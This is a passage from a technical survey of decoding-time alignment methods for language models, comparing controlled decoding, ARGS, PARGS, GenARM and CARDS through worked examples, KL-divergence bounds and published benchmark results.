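In the worked example, a scorer that already predicted 0.2 for token a and 0.8 for token b would give the prefix before them a target of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, which is exactly right and doesn't vary with which token is sampled. But if it predicted 0.3 for token a, the target would be 0.45. Information about rewards enters only at the end of an answer and reaches earlier prefixes through the scorer's own predictions, so errors in those predictions also affect the earlier targets.

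| | CD-FUDGE | CD-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Target for an unfinished prefix | The final reward of one sampled answer | The scorer's average prediction over next tokens |
| Training answers | Written by the base model | From any source, each with a reward |
| Use of the base model | To write the answers | To give next-token probabilities during training |
| Main source of error | Chance in how the answer ended | Mistakes in the scorer's current predictions |

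CD-Q can therefore learn from an existing collection of answers. But its targets also include predictions for tokens that no answer in the collection used at that point, and the data may never correct those predictions.

In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) prefer fixed targets, as in CD-FUDGE. They argue that training a deep network on its own changing predictions is notoriously unstable, whereas predicting recorded rewards is ordinary supervised learning. Mudgal and colleagues point to a modified form of their procedure that has a proof of convergence, but they describe the simpler version. Han and colleagues use a compromise called TD(λ), whose targets blend the final reward with the scorer's predictions at later prefixes. Here λ sets the blend and is unrelated to the guidance weight.

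A third option is to sample more endings for each unfinished text. *MAVIS* (Multi-Objective Alignment via Inference-Time Value-Guided Selection, 2025), a method for steering toward several goals, takes its training targets from completions of unfinished texts. In the example, averaging 16 endings of the same text would cut the standard deviation of the target from 0.4 to 0.1, but would require generating 16 times as much text.

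### How good were the scorers?

Mudgal and colleagues compared CD-FUDGE and CD-Q on finished answers. When the reward was the length of the answer, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's, and they suspect this is why CD-FUDGE did worse at choosing between blocks of text. With a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two were about equally accurate. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, CD-FUDGE gave the human-preferred answer the higher score 62.9% of the time, and CD-Q did so 63.1% of the time.

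The reward model that supplied the training signal got 70.9% of the same pairs right. A perfect prefix scorer would have matched that figure, because the value of a finished answer is its reward. Both scorers fell about 8 points short, even though finished answers should have been the easiest to score. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. The scorers had also trained on Reddit conversations, so the difference between training and test material may have contributed.

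Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the CD-FUDGE loss in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. The loss gives every prefix of an answer the same target, whatever each part contributed. In their tests, scorers trained this way gave nearly constant predictions after the first few tokens. Such a scorer barely separates the candidates, so guidance has little effect. As the split of the squared error shows, the shared target would do no harm with unlimited data, so the problem comes from limited samples, not the loss itself.

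The alternative loss requires only that the scorer's average prediction over an answer match the reward. The predictions did vary more, but this loss doesn't determine their individual values. For a two-token answer with a reward of 0.6, predictions of 0.6 and 0.6 fit perfectly, and so do 0.2 and 1.0. The predictions may be useful for guiding decoding, but they no longer estimate the expected final reward.

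Hu and colleagues also inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." halfway through answers. In one pairing of model and dataset, the predictions of the scorer trained with the new loss were 4.80 standard deviations lower for the nonsense than for the rest of the answer, compared with 1.28 for the scorer trained with the CD-FUDGE loss. They count this in favour of the new loss, but a correct value function would drop at the nonsense and stay low, because the finished answer would still contain it. Its predictions for the nonsense would be only about one standard deviation below those for the rest, since half the answer comes before the drop and half after it. The test therefore favours scorers that flag bad words over scorers that predict the final reward.

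### A trained scorer against an off-the-shelf reward model

ARGS and token-level controlled decoding both add w times a number to each token's score, and the only real difference is where that number comes from. ARGS uses a reward model's score for the text so far, but Rashid and colleagues prove that the usual training can leave scores for unfinished text arbitrary. Controlled decoding uses a prediction of the reward the finished text will receive.

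At a high reward weight, ARGS can pick a token that scores well now over one likely to lead to a better answer. Controlled decoding's prefix scorer, if accurate, favours the second token, and a higher weight strengthens that preference. But controlled decoding needs a new round of training for each reward, which Khanov and colleagues designed ARGS to avoid.

Hu and colleagues tested both approaches, with guidance at every token, on two small recent models. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday tasks. A separate reward model graded the answers, and higher scores are better.

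| Model and prompts | No guidance | ARGS | Scorer with the CD-FUDGE loss | Scorer with the averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

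ARGS helped a little on harmful requests and made Qwen's answers to ordinary instructions much worse. The trained scorers improved on the unsteered model in all four rows. The comparison is not quite even, because the scorers were trained on the outputs of a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while ARGS used one the size of the model it steered. The grader also came from the same family as the reward model used to train the scorers, so the two may rate answers similarly.

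These scorers were also trained on existing datasets, partly written by 17 other language models, instead of on samples from the base model, so they don't quite predict the value that Mudgal and colleagues defined. They still worked, which suggests that a rough prediction of the final reward can guide decoding better than an off-the-shelf reward model's score for the unfinished text.

### What the optimality theorem covers

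The theorem shows that $q$ is the best distribution for one token, assuming the base model then finishes the answer. In practice the decoder also steers every later token, so the value describes continuations from the base model rather than those the decoder produces.

With exact values, this mismatch cannot make the expected reward worse than the base model's. The base model scores $J = 0$, so the maximum is at least zero. At that maximum, $wA$ is at least as large as the KL divergence, which is never negative, so the advantage is never negative either. The steered model's expected final reward is the value of the prompt, which is the base model's expected reward, plus the expected advantages of all the steps. In the worked example, steering the later tokens as well would give an expected reward of at least 0.55.

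Guaranteeing an improvement is weaker than guaranteeing the best result for whole answers. Mudgal and colleagues call their per-token problem more restrictive than the one RLHF solves, and Zhou and colleagues show that the per-token solution generally differs from the tilted distribution.

The guarantee of improvement depends on exact values, which *MAVIS* calls infeasible for language generation. If the scorer in the worked example rated token a at 0.9 instead of 0.2 and rated token b correctly, then at w = 2 the probability of b would fall to 0.26 and the expected reward to 0.36, below the unsteered model's 0.38. With two tokens, steering lowers the expected reward whenever the scorer ranks them in the wrong order, and a larger w increases the loss. With a whole vocabulary, the exponential also favours tokens whose values the scorer overestimates.

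Steering also leads the decoder to prefixes that the base model would rarely write. A scorer trained only on base-model answers was trained on few such prefixes, so it may be least accurate on them, even though the decoder relies on it most there. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the scorer in rounds. The method samples four answers per prompt, trains a scorer, uses it to steer the model, and trains again on the steered answers. After two rounds, the paper reports higher rewards than its baselines on summarization, dialogue and instruction following. From the second round on, however, the scorer predicts what the steered model would achieve, so its training target changes each round.

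Zhou and colleagues avoid this moving target. They have the steered model write the first part of each training answer, up to a random point, and the base model write the rest. This trains the scorer on the kind of prefixes it will score in use, while the rewards still come from the base model's endings.

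## What changes when blocks of text are scored instead of tokens?

A prefix scorer can score a partial answer of any length, so the decoder does not have to use it at every token. Mudgal and colleagues also used their scorer to choose between blocks of M tokens that the base model generates without guidance. Their theorem supports the token-level rule, but in most of their experiments the block-level method did better.

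### Choosing a block

1. The base model independently samples N continuations of the current prefix, each M tokens long.
2. The prefix scorer reads the prefix with each continuation attached and returns a value.
3. The decoder keeps the continuation with the highest value and discards the rest.
4. The procedure starts again from the longer prefix, and stops once the decoder keeps a continuation that contains the end marker.

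In symbols, the decoder keeps

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z \in \{z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(N)}\}} V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}, z), \qquad z^{(i)} \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

where each $z^{(i)}$ is a block of M tokens. The guidance weight w has disappeared, and N sets the strength of the steering instead. With N = 1 the decoder simply reproduces the base model.

Block selection depends only on the order of the values, whereas the token-level rule also depends on their size. In the earlier example, tokens a and b had base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and values of 0.2 and 0.8. With M = 1 and N = 2, the decoder picks b unless both samples are a, so b has a probability of 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. This probability would be the same if b's value were 0.21, but the token-level rule at w = 2 would then raise b's probability only from 0.300 to 0.304. Block selection is therefore unaffected if the scorer's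 scale is wrong, but a tiny difference in predicted value, which may be noise, affects the choice as much as a large one.

When the block length M is 1, the method samples a few candidate tokens at each step and keeps the best one, instead of reweighting the vocabulary. When M is at least the length of the longest answer, the method chooses once among N finished answers, which is best-of-N with the learned scorer in place of the reward model. If the scorer were exact, this would be ordinary best-of-N, because the value of a finished answer is its reward.

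### Why a small N can be enough

Suppose an answer consists of four blocks, each independently good with probability one half. One answer in 16 is good in all four blocks, so best-of-6 finds such an answer 32% of the time. Block-level selection with N = 6 fails at a given block only if all six candidates are bad, which happens once in 64 times, so all four blocks are good 94% of the time. Both methods sample the same amount of text at N = 6, but best-of-N would need 44 answers to reach 94%.

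*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses an additive reward of this kind, which scores each symbol of the text separately. With such a reward, picking the best of n samples symbol by symbol avoids the exponential growth in n that long blocks require. This result is harder to apply to real text, because whether a second sentence is good depends on the first, and the decoder can only predict how good a block will turn out to be.

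### How far blocks move the text from the base model

Beirami and colleagues extended their bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N to blocks. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its blocks, so the divergence is a sum as well. Each block is a best-of-N choice given the text before it, and adds at most log N − (N−1)/N. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \left(\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}\right)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lceil \frac{T}{M} \right\rceil\right]$$

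where T is the number of tokens in the answer, the half-brackets round up, and the expectation covers the answers that the steered decoder writes. For N = 6, the bound is 1.79 − 0.83 = 0.96 nats per block. An answer of 128 tokens has four blocks of 32, which makes 3.8 nats in all.

Best-of-N reaches 3.8 nats only when N is about 125. For several block lengths, the table gives the N whose bound for a 128-token answer is closest to 3.8 nats.

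| Block length M | Blocks | N | KL bound (nats) | Tokens sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 2 | 3.1 | 256 |
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 3.5 | 384 |
| 32 | 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 768 |
| 64 | 2 | 17 | 3.8 | 2,176 |
| 128 (best-of-N) | 1 | 125 | 3.8 | 16,000 |

Scoring blocks of 32 tokens can thus shift the model's output about as far as best-of-125 does while sampling a twentieth as much text. The bound holds for any scorer, even a useless one, so it doesn't show whether the shift improves the output.

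The bound on divergence is also looser for short blocks. As with whole answers, it overstates the divergence when the base model is likely to produce the same sample twice, and this is common with single tokens because they often have probabilities close to 1. Suppose the next token is one of two, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and N = 6. The true divergence is 0.44 nats if the scorer prefers the unlikely token and 0.11 if it prefers the likely one, but the bound is 0.96 in both cases. Repeats are much rarer among 32-token stretches of open-ended text, so the bound should be closer to the true divergence there.

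### The experiments on PaLM 2

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023, as the base model and as the starting point for the prefix scorers. They compared their methods with best-of-N and with training the model by PPO, DPO or identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with extra regularization. DPO and IPO used pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by the reward, which makes them stronger baselines than versions trained on a fixed dataset.

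The results are curves of reward or win rate against KL divergence, and a better method gains more at the same divergence. The curves stop at 10 nats because models show clear signs of over-optimization beyond that. The curves for token-level control and the trained models come from varying the strength of the scorer or the KL penalty. Those for best-of-N and blocks come from varying N, and they use an upper bound on the divergence. The true divergence may be lower, so the bound can only put blocks at a disadvantage and cannot explain any win over a trained model.

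The first experiment used the logarithm of the token count as the reward, to encourage long answers in Reddit conversations. Length is easy to measure and leaves no room for over-optimization. Choosing blocks with the CD-Q scorer and N = 6 gave nearly the same length and divergence as best-of-N with N = 50. The bound on divergence is 2.93 nats for best-of-50, about three times the 0.96 nats for a single block, so the answers must have averaged about three blocks. Token-level control with either scorer beat DPO and IPO. Choosing blocks with CD-FUDGE did far worse than choosing them with CD-Q.

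However, answer length may make block selection look better than it is. A decoder can lengthen an answer just by rejecting candidates that contain the end marker, without judging their quality.

The second, harder experiment used a reward model trained on HH-RLHF preference pairs to score helpfulness and harmlessness. The prefix scorers and trained baselines learned from those scores. PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, then compared the steered answers with the base model's. Token-level control gave little improvement, but blockwise control gave a substantial improvement with either prefix scorer. Blockwise CD-Q was well ahead of PPO and IPO, though blockwise control did not match best-of-N with either scorer.

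The pattern was similar for summaries of Reddit posts, again with PaLM 2-L as the judge. CD-Q blocks beat IPO but fell short of best-of-N. That comparison did not include token-level control.

Best-of-N had an advantage in the last two experiments because it ranked answers with the reward model itself, while blockwise selection used a prefix scorer trained to imitate that model. The comparison therefore changes both the length of the text being selected and the quality of the scorer. Ranking best-of-N's answers with the prefix scorer would have separated the two effects. If best-of-N had then fallen to the level of blockwise selection, the scorer would explain the gap. Without that test, the results do not show that choosing whole answers is better in itself.

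### Block length and sampling budget

Mudgal and colleagues repeated the helpfulness and harmlessness experiment with different block lengths. Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL divergence. The best length they tried was 32 tokens, but longer blocks might do better. They didn't test any, arguing that longer blocks would lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-N.

The comparison holds divergence equal, but not the amount of sampled text. In the table above, blocks of 8 tokens use a third as much sampled text as blocks of 32, so the ranking could be different at an equal sampling budget. The plotted bound also overstates the divergence most for short blocks, which makes their curves look worse than they are. It is unknown how much of the trend this explains.

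There is no general theoretical reason for finer control to do worse at a given divergence. For the additive reward, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that exponential reweighting yields the same reward and divergence whether it acts on symbols or on blocks, once the weights match. The worse results with short blocks must therefore come from something this model leaves out, such as errors in the scorer or the dependence of later text on earlier text.

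Another experiment with length as the reward held the sampling budget fixed. Block-level decoding samples N candidates in parallel, while a DPO-trained model normally writes one answer, so Mudgal and colleagues gave DPO best-of-N with the same N. They tried N = 4, 8 and 16, and varied the block length to move along the curve. CD-Q blocks did better at every N, by a wider margin as N grew. They suggest from this that block-level CD-Q is "strictly better than DPO", but a length reward is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Block-level selection and best-of-N tied on helpfulness and harmlessness when both were applied to a DPO-trained model with N = 4.

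The best block length also depends on the task. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Blocks of 4,096 tokens gave higher accuracy than shorter or longer ones at all three sampling budgets. Answers averaged 11,219 tokens with search, so the best setting made only about three choices per partial answer.

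Unlike plain block selection, their procedure keeps N/2 partial answers, samples two continuations of each, and chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by the scorer's values. Keeping only the best partial answer, as controlled decoding does, was less accurate. When the search returned the highest-scoring answer instead of voting, it showed no such benefit over selecting among whole answers. The result supports using long blocks for long reasoning but only weakly supports plain block selection.

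In pilot experiments with short blocks, Liu and colleagues found that guiding blocks instead of single tokens was as effective and ran faster. Their method samples from candidates reweighted by the exponential of their values, whereas controlled decoding picks the single best block, so the experiments do not test whether that rule works well with short blocks.

### Blocks against best-of-N at equal cost

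Mudgal and colleagues found that blocks did worse than best-of-N on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite on prompts from the same dataset. It compares 16-token blocks with whole answers of up to 256 tokens on 1,024 prompts, using the lowest of several rewards as the score. Blocks with N = 4 scored higher than best-of-16.

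The two findings are compatible because one compares reward per sample, while the other, from Mudgal and colleagues, compares reward at equal divergence from the base model. A 256-token answer has 16 blocks of 16 tokens. With N = 4, each block adds up to 0.64 nats of divergence, so the bound for the whole answer is 10.2 nats, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. Blockwise selection easily achieves more reward per sample when it is allowed to diverge this much further, but the advantage can disappear at equal divergence. The 10.2 nats are also just past the point at which Mudgal and colleagues stopped trusting the reward.

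*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, with equal amounts of sampling, on eight open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its method keeps the total number of sampled blocks fixed but samples more of them early in the answer. For an answer of four blocks and a total of twelve samples, for example, it might sample 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates instead of 3 for each block. GPT-4.1 compared the results with unsteered answers to 300 prompts per task. The front-loaded schedule had a higher win rate than best-of-30 in 31 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. On HH-RLHF, its win rate averaged 77%, compared with 70% for best-of-30.

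Much of that advantage may belong to the schedule. The even schedule, which is ordinary block-level decoding, appears in the detailed results for one model, DeepSeek-7B:

| Average reward, DeepSeek-7B | Harmlessness | Positive sentiment | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Best-of-N | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Even blocks | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Front-loaded blocks | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

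An even block schedule performs almost the same as best-of-N here, and the front-loaded schedule is only slightly better. Quamar and colleagues report higher win rates than best-of-N, with front-loading performing best, but they do not control for KL divergence. They score the blocks with existing reward models and do not train a prefix scorer for the base model.

They front-load because early candidates differ more. On 50 prompts, the variance of the reward model's scores fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. They interpret this as the model becoming more certain as the answer proceeds. Part of the fall has a simpler cause, which is that all candidates for the fourth block share the first three, and the reward model's input includes that shared text each time. Either way, an extra candidate helps less late in the answer.

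### Why might blocks work better than tokens?

Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise CD-Q outperformed token-level control on length and on helpfulness and harmlessness, but they did not isolate the cause. They used blocks to try to gain some of the advantage of best-of-N, which does very well on the trade-off between reward and divergence. They cite theoretical work showing that best-of-N approximately samples from the tilted distribution. But that theory covers a single choice among finished answers with known rewards, and it may not apply to a series of choices made with an imperfect scorer.

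The quality of the scorers is a more concrete possible explanation. Both were about 8 points less accurate than the reward model on the HH-RLHF test pairs. The gap was wider on the training pairs, where accuracy was 0.63 for CD-FUDGE and 0.62 for CD-Q, against 0.80 for the reward model. The scorers had therefore learned a less accurate approximation of the reward, rather than memorizing the training pairs and failing on new ones.

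Mudgal and colleagues treat this as a sanity check that a usable scorer must pass, not as proof that the scorer works. The decoder has to rank unfinished answers, which neither this check nor the length test covered.

"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" suggests that noisy predictions may have held CD-FUDGE back on the length task. This is plausible, because keeping the highest of N predictions favours candidates that the scorer overrates. If six candidates are equally good and the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the winner's score is on average 1.27 standard deviations too high. The results for helpfulness and harmlessness also fit this explanation, since the two scorers were about equally accurate there and both selected good blocks. But two tasks are weak evidence, and nobody varied the noise alone.

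Noise in the scorer might also explain why longer blocks do better than shorter ones. Two candidates that differ in one token will usually lead to similar rewards, so the scorer's error can easily exceed the real difference. If each token contributed an independent amount to the expected reward, the spread between candidates would grow with the square root of the block length M, and would be 5.7 times as large for a block of 32 tokens as for a single token. The scorer's error would not necessarily grow with it. Measuring how often a scorer ranks two continuations correctly at different block lengths would test this conjecture.

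Later experiments varied the scorer while keeping the search the same. Liu and colleagues used a block-level beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once, to generate summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model. The average reward was 3.2 without guidance, 3.55 with an ordinary reward model scoring the blocks, 4.05 with a CD-FUDGE scorer and 4.3 with their own scorer. Wang and colleagues replaced the scorer's choice of blocks with a random choice and kept the weighted vote at the end. Accuracy fell at every sampling budget, so using the scorer to choose blocks improved accuracy beyond what the final vote achieved alone.

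## Can a reward model trained on whole answers judge a partial one?

ARGS scores every unfinished text with a reward model trained only on finished ones. In response, some researchers train the scorer on prefixes, while others keep the ordinary reward model and choose more carefully where to apply it.

### What the training loss leaves open

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the rewards of the two finished answers. Two reward models that give every finished answer the same reward therefore have the same loss, even if they score prefixes very differently. Suppose both models give the preferred answer a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 0. One model might score the first halves of these answers at 1.5 and 0.2, and the other at −1 and 1. The loss is the same for both, but using the second model would steer ARGS away from the preferred answer.

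Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model that minimizes the loss on finished answers may still give a prefix any score. They write the score of a text as the sum of its token rewards. Preference data constrain only the totals, and there are far more token rewards than totals. If a three-token answer has a reward of 2, its tokens could contribute 2, 0 and 0, or 5, −4 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2.

The last of these is their extreme case, in which every prefix scores zero and only the finished answer gets a reward. ARGS then adds zero to every candidate that leaves the answer unfinished and changes only the score of the end marker, so the base model chooses among the other tokens as it would without guidance. With w = 1.5, a reward of 2 multiplies the odds of stopping by about 20, and a reward of −2 divides them by about 20. Guidance would therefore affect when the answer ends but hardly anything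 in it, whereas RLHF generally changes the probabilities at every position.

The theorem concerns what the loss permits, but a trained network may still score prefixes sensibly, because it uses the same weights for prefixes and finished answers, and half an answer often resembles a short whole one. ARGS raised the reward of finished answers, which it could hardly have done if its prefix scores were pure noise.

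### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues propose a remedy, PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling), that keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but applies it to prefixes. If answer $y_w$ beat answer $y_l$, they assume that the first $i$ tokens of $y_w$ also beat the first $i$ tokens of $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{w,\le i}) - r(x, y_{l,\le i})\big)$$

Training on prefixes of every length would make the dataset enormous, so PARGS trains its reward model on a random subset of prefixes, 1.5 to 2 times the size of the original data. Decoding works as in ARGS, except that PARGS normally samples the next token instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

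No annotator compared these prefixes, and Rashid and colleagues concede that people would find this hard. The scores can still be interpreted because the prefixes inherit their labels from whole answers. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the sigmoid of the difference between two prefix scores equals the probability that an answer beginning with the first prefix beats an answer beginning with the second. If answers beginning with the first prefix win 75% of the time, its score should be higher by log 3, or about 1.10.

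A reward model's scores for partial answers can match the win rates exactly only in special cases, because one number per prefix cannot reproduce every set of win rates. Suppose prefix A always leads to a reward of 0, prefix B to 4 or −4 with equal chance, and prefix C always to 2. A beats B half the time, so the two need equal scores. But equal scores would give them the same win rate against C, and A beats C 12% of the time while B beats C 44% of the time. The trained model's scores can therefore only approximate these win rates.

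A PARGS score also differs from the value that controlled decoding estimates. The value reflects both how often an answer wins and by how much, but the PARGS score reflects only how often. The PARGS score is also based on the endings in the preference data, rather than on endings written by the base model. PARGS therefore does not need a new scorer for each base model, but its scores may reflect endings that the base model would never write.

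Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with ARGS on three tasks, with 100 test samples each. A separate reward model, trained on finished answers, graded the results.

| Task and base model | ARGS | PARGS, greedy | PARGS, sampled | p-value, sampled PARGS against ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 large | 1.57 | 2.06 | 2.36 | 0.000005 |
| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.46 |
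| UltraFeedback instructions, Zephyr-7B | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Training the reward model on prefixes clearly helped with summaries but made no detectable difference on HH-RLHF, where the greedy version of PARGS tied with ARGS. The greedy version is the fairer comparison because ARGS is greedy too. PARGS trailed best-of-N on both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

A CD-FUDGE scorer did worse than ARGS on all three tasks, although it too was trained on prefixes. The gap was large for summaries (0.32 against 1.57) and within the margin of error on the other two tasks. Training on prefixes therefore does not by itself guarantee better guidance, though Hu and colleagues later found the opposite ranking on other models.

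The translation test looks more damaging to ARGS. Rashid and colleagues used Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to translate from English to German. They trained the reward model on translations that people had corrected, treating the corrected version as preferred to the original. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

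| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 31.7 ± 3.6 |
| ARGS | 29.4 ± 3.4 |
| PARGS, greedy | 33.2 ± 3.5 |

ARGS made the translations worse and PARGS made them better, as the theory suggests, but the error bars are much wider than the gaps. If the error bars are standard errors and the runs are independent, the 3.8-point difference between PARGS and ARGS has a standard error of about 4.9. A test comparing the methods sentence by sentence might have been more decisive, but the paper reports none for translation.

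### When the data finish a good opening badly

The score PARGS gives a prefix depends on how the preference data happen to continue it. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses three comparisons to show how this can go wrong.

Suppose the training data contains three comparisons. The best possible answer beats a middling one, and the middling one beats both a poor answer and a worse one. The middling answer begins with opening Q, and the other three begin with opening P, which differs from Q only in its last token. Answers that begin with P therefore win only one of the three comparisons, and PARGS learns a score for P that is log 2, or 0.69, below the score for Q. At w = 1.5, guidance cuts the odds of choosing P over Q to about a third of their value without guidance, although only P can lead to the best answer.

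More data of the same kind would not help, because the learned scores already match the win rates exactly. PARGS treats a prefix as bad when most of the recorded answers that begin with it are bad.

The same paper makes a similar objection to controlled decoding. Suppose the base model is equally likely to finish P with an answer worth 6 or one worth −6, and would always finish Q with an answer worth 4. The value of P is 0 and the value of Q is 4, so guidance favours Q, even though the best answer begins with P.

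Whether this is a mistake depends on how the rest of the answer is generated. If the base model writes it alone, Q is the better choice, because P's endings average zero. If the decoder continues to steer, it may well avoid the ending worth −6, and then P is better. Rashid and colleagues propose scoring a prefix by its best possible ending, which gives P a score of 6, and they train a model to do this for all next tokens in one pass. They argue that a score meant to improve the base model should not depend on that model. But the base model still writes most of the text, and their method would give an excellent score to a prefix whose only excellent ending has a one-in-a-million probability.

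### A reward made of token scores

GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, changes the form of the reward model so that it has a score for every prefix. Their autoregressive reward model is a second language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward of an answer is the log-probability that this model assigns to it:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses this sum, multiplied by a constant, as the reward in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers. Each term is the reward for one token, and the running total up to any token is the score of that prefix. The decoder multiplies the base model's probability for a token by $\pi_r$'s probability raised to the power w. Since $\pi_r$ gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once, the decoder needs only one pass through $\pi_r$ per token.

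This form might seem to restrict the rewards that the model can express, because a log-probability is never positive and the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. Xu and colleagues prove that it does not. For any reward $r$, the function

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \log \sum_{z} e^{\,r(x,z)}$$

is a log-probability. It differs from $r$ only by a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and such a constant changes neither the preferences nor the tilted distribution.

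GenARM's requirement that probabilities sum to 1 also removes the freedom that Rashid and colleagues' theorem identifies in ordinary reward models, where reward can move from the last token to the first without changing any answer's total. In GenARM, raising the probability of one opening lowers that of the others. If training fixed the reward of every possible answer, it would therefore fix every prefix score too.

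However, such a score is not the expected final reward. Suppose opening A has two possible endings, with rewards of 1 and 0, and opening B has one, with a reward of 1. If the constant in the loss is 1, $\pi_r$ gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42. A scores higher because it has more endings, although its average reward is lower. Most possible endings are nonsense that no annotator compared, but Xu and colleagues start $\pi_r$ from a fine-tuned language model, which already gives nonsense a low probability, so the effect may be small in practice.

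In the GenARM paper's GPT-4 comparison on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, GenARM beat ARGS on 65.3%, tied on 8.2% and lost on 26.4%. It was about level with DPO, winning 48.0% and losing 45.1%. In the paper's separate experiment with Tulu 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, ARGS's answers often turned into gibberish as they got longer.

GenARM's lead over ARGS is far too large to come from ties or sampling error. Better prefix scores may not be the only cause, because GenARM also scores the whole vocabulary instead of a short list and uses a newly trained reward model.

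### Scoring only complete segments

In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep the ordinary reward model but change where the decoder uses it. They argue that the model remains accurate on partial text that stops at a natural boundary, such as the end of a clause. Their method, CARDS, samples one segment at a time and uses the reward model only to decide whether to keep each segment.

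The base model's uncertainty marks the boundaries. Language models tend to be confident in the middle of a phrase and unsure how the next one will begin. CARDS measures this with the entropy of the next-token distribution:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

When the entropy reaches a threshold, the segment ends at the previous token. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 3.0 for LLaMA-7B, which is the entropy of a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens. They also cap segment length, for example at 32 tokens, and recommend a threshold that divides each answer into 5 to 10 segments.

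The reward model then scores the prompt and the answer up to the end of the new segment. CARDS draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the segment if that number is below

$$\exp\big(w\,[\,r(x, y_{\le t}) - \tau(t)\,]\big)$$

where $\tau(t)$ is a target reward. A segment that reaches the target always passes. Li and colleagues used the equivalent of w = 1.43, at which a segment 0.7 points short passes 37% of the time and one 1.4 points short passes 14% of the time. If the segment fails, the base model writes another.

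True rejection sampling would draw from the tilted distribution for the segment, but it needs a target at least as high as the best possible score. CARDS sets a lower target to save time, so it treats all segments that score above it alike.

Li and colleagues found that longer prefixes score higher on average, so they raise the target as the answer grows. This finding is hard to reconcile with their claim that the reward model approximates the value function at segment boundaries. By the Bellman identity, the average value of text written by the base model is the same at every length. The reward model's scores must therefore also reflect something else, perhaps how complete the answer looks. The drift with length does little harm when the decoder compares prefixes of similar length, and the rising target partly corrects for it.

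Li and colleagues tested the accuracy claim on HH-RLHF with LLaMA-7B. They measured how often the reward model preferred the right answer when given only some of the segments, and how closely its scores for partial answers correlated with those for whole ones. Of the scoring schemes they compared, dividing answers into segments by entropy and scoring them with an ordinary reward model came closest to the accuracy on full answers. Its scores also correlated strongly with the final reward.

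The results for complete answers of up to 128 tokens were also favourable:

| LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF | Reward | GPT-4 score | Base-model calls per answer | Reward-model calls per answer | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.80 | 5.26 | – | – | – |
| Best-of-N | 7.65 | 5.80 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| ARGS | 7.85 | 5.82 | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| CARDS | 8.30 | 6.28 | 833 | 39 | 76 |

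In Li and colleagues' tests, CARDS had the highest scores and took about a third as long as ARGS. Their figures work out to 45 seconds per answer for CARDS and 143 for ARGS. This speed comparison puts ARGS at a disadvantage, because its 5,120 calls correspond to 40 candidates per token, four times as many as Khanov and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues timed the same methods and found ARGS faster, at 7.7 seconds per answer against 87 for CARDS. Differences in the code must account for much of this disagreement, so neither speed ranking is safe to generalize.

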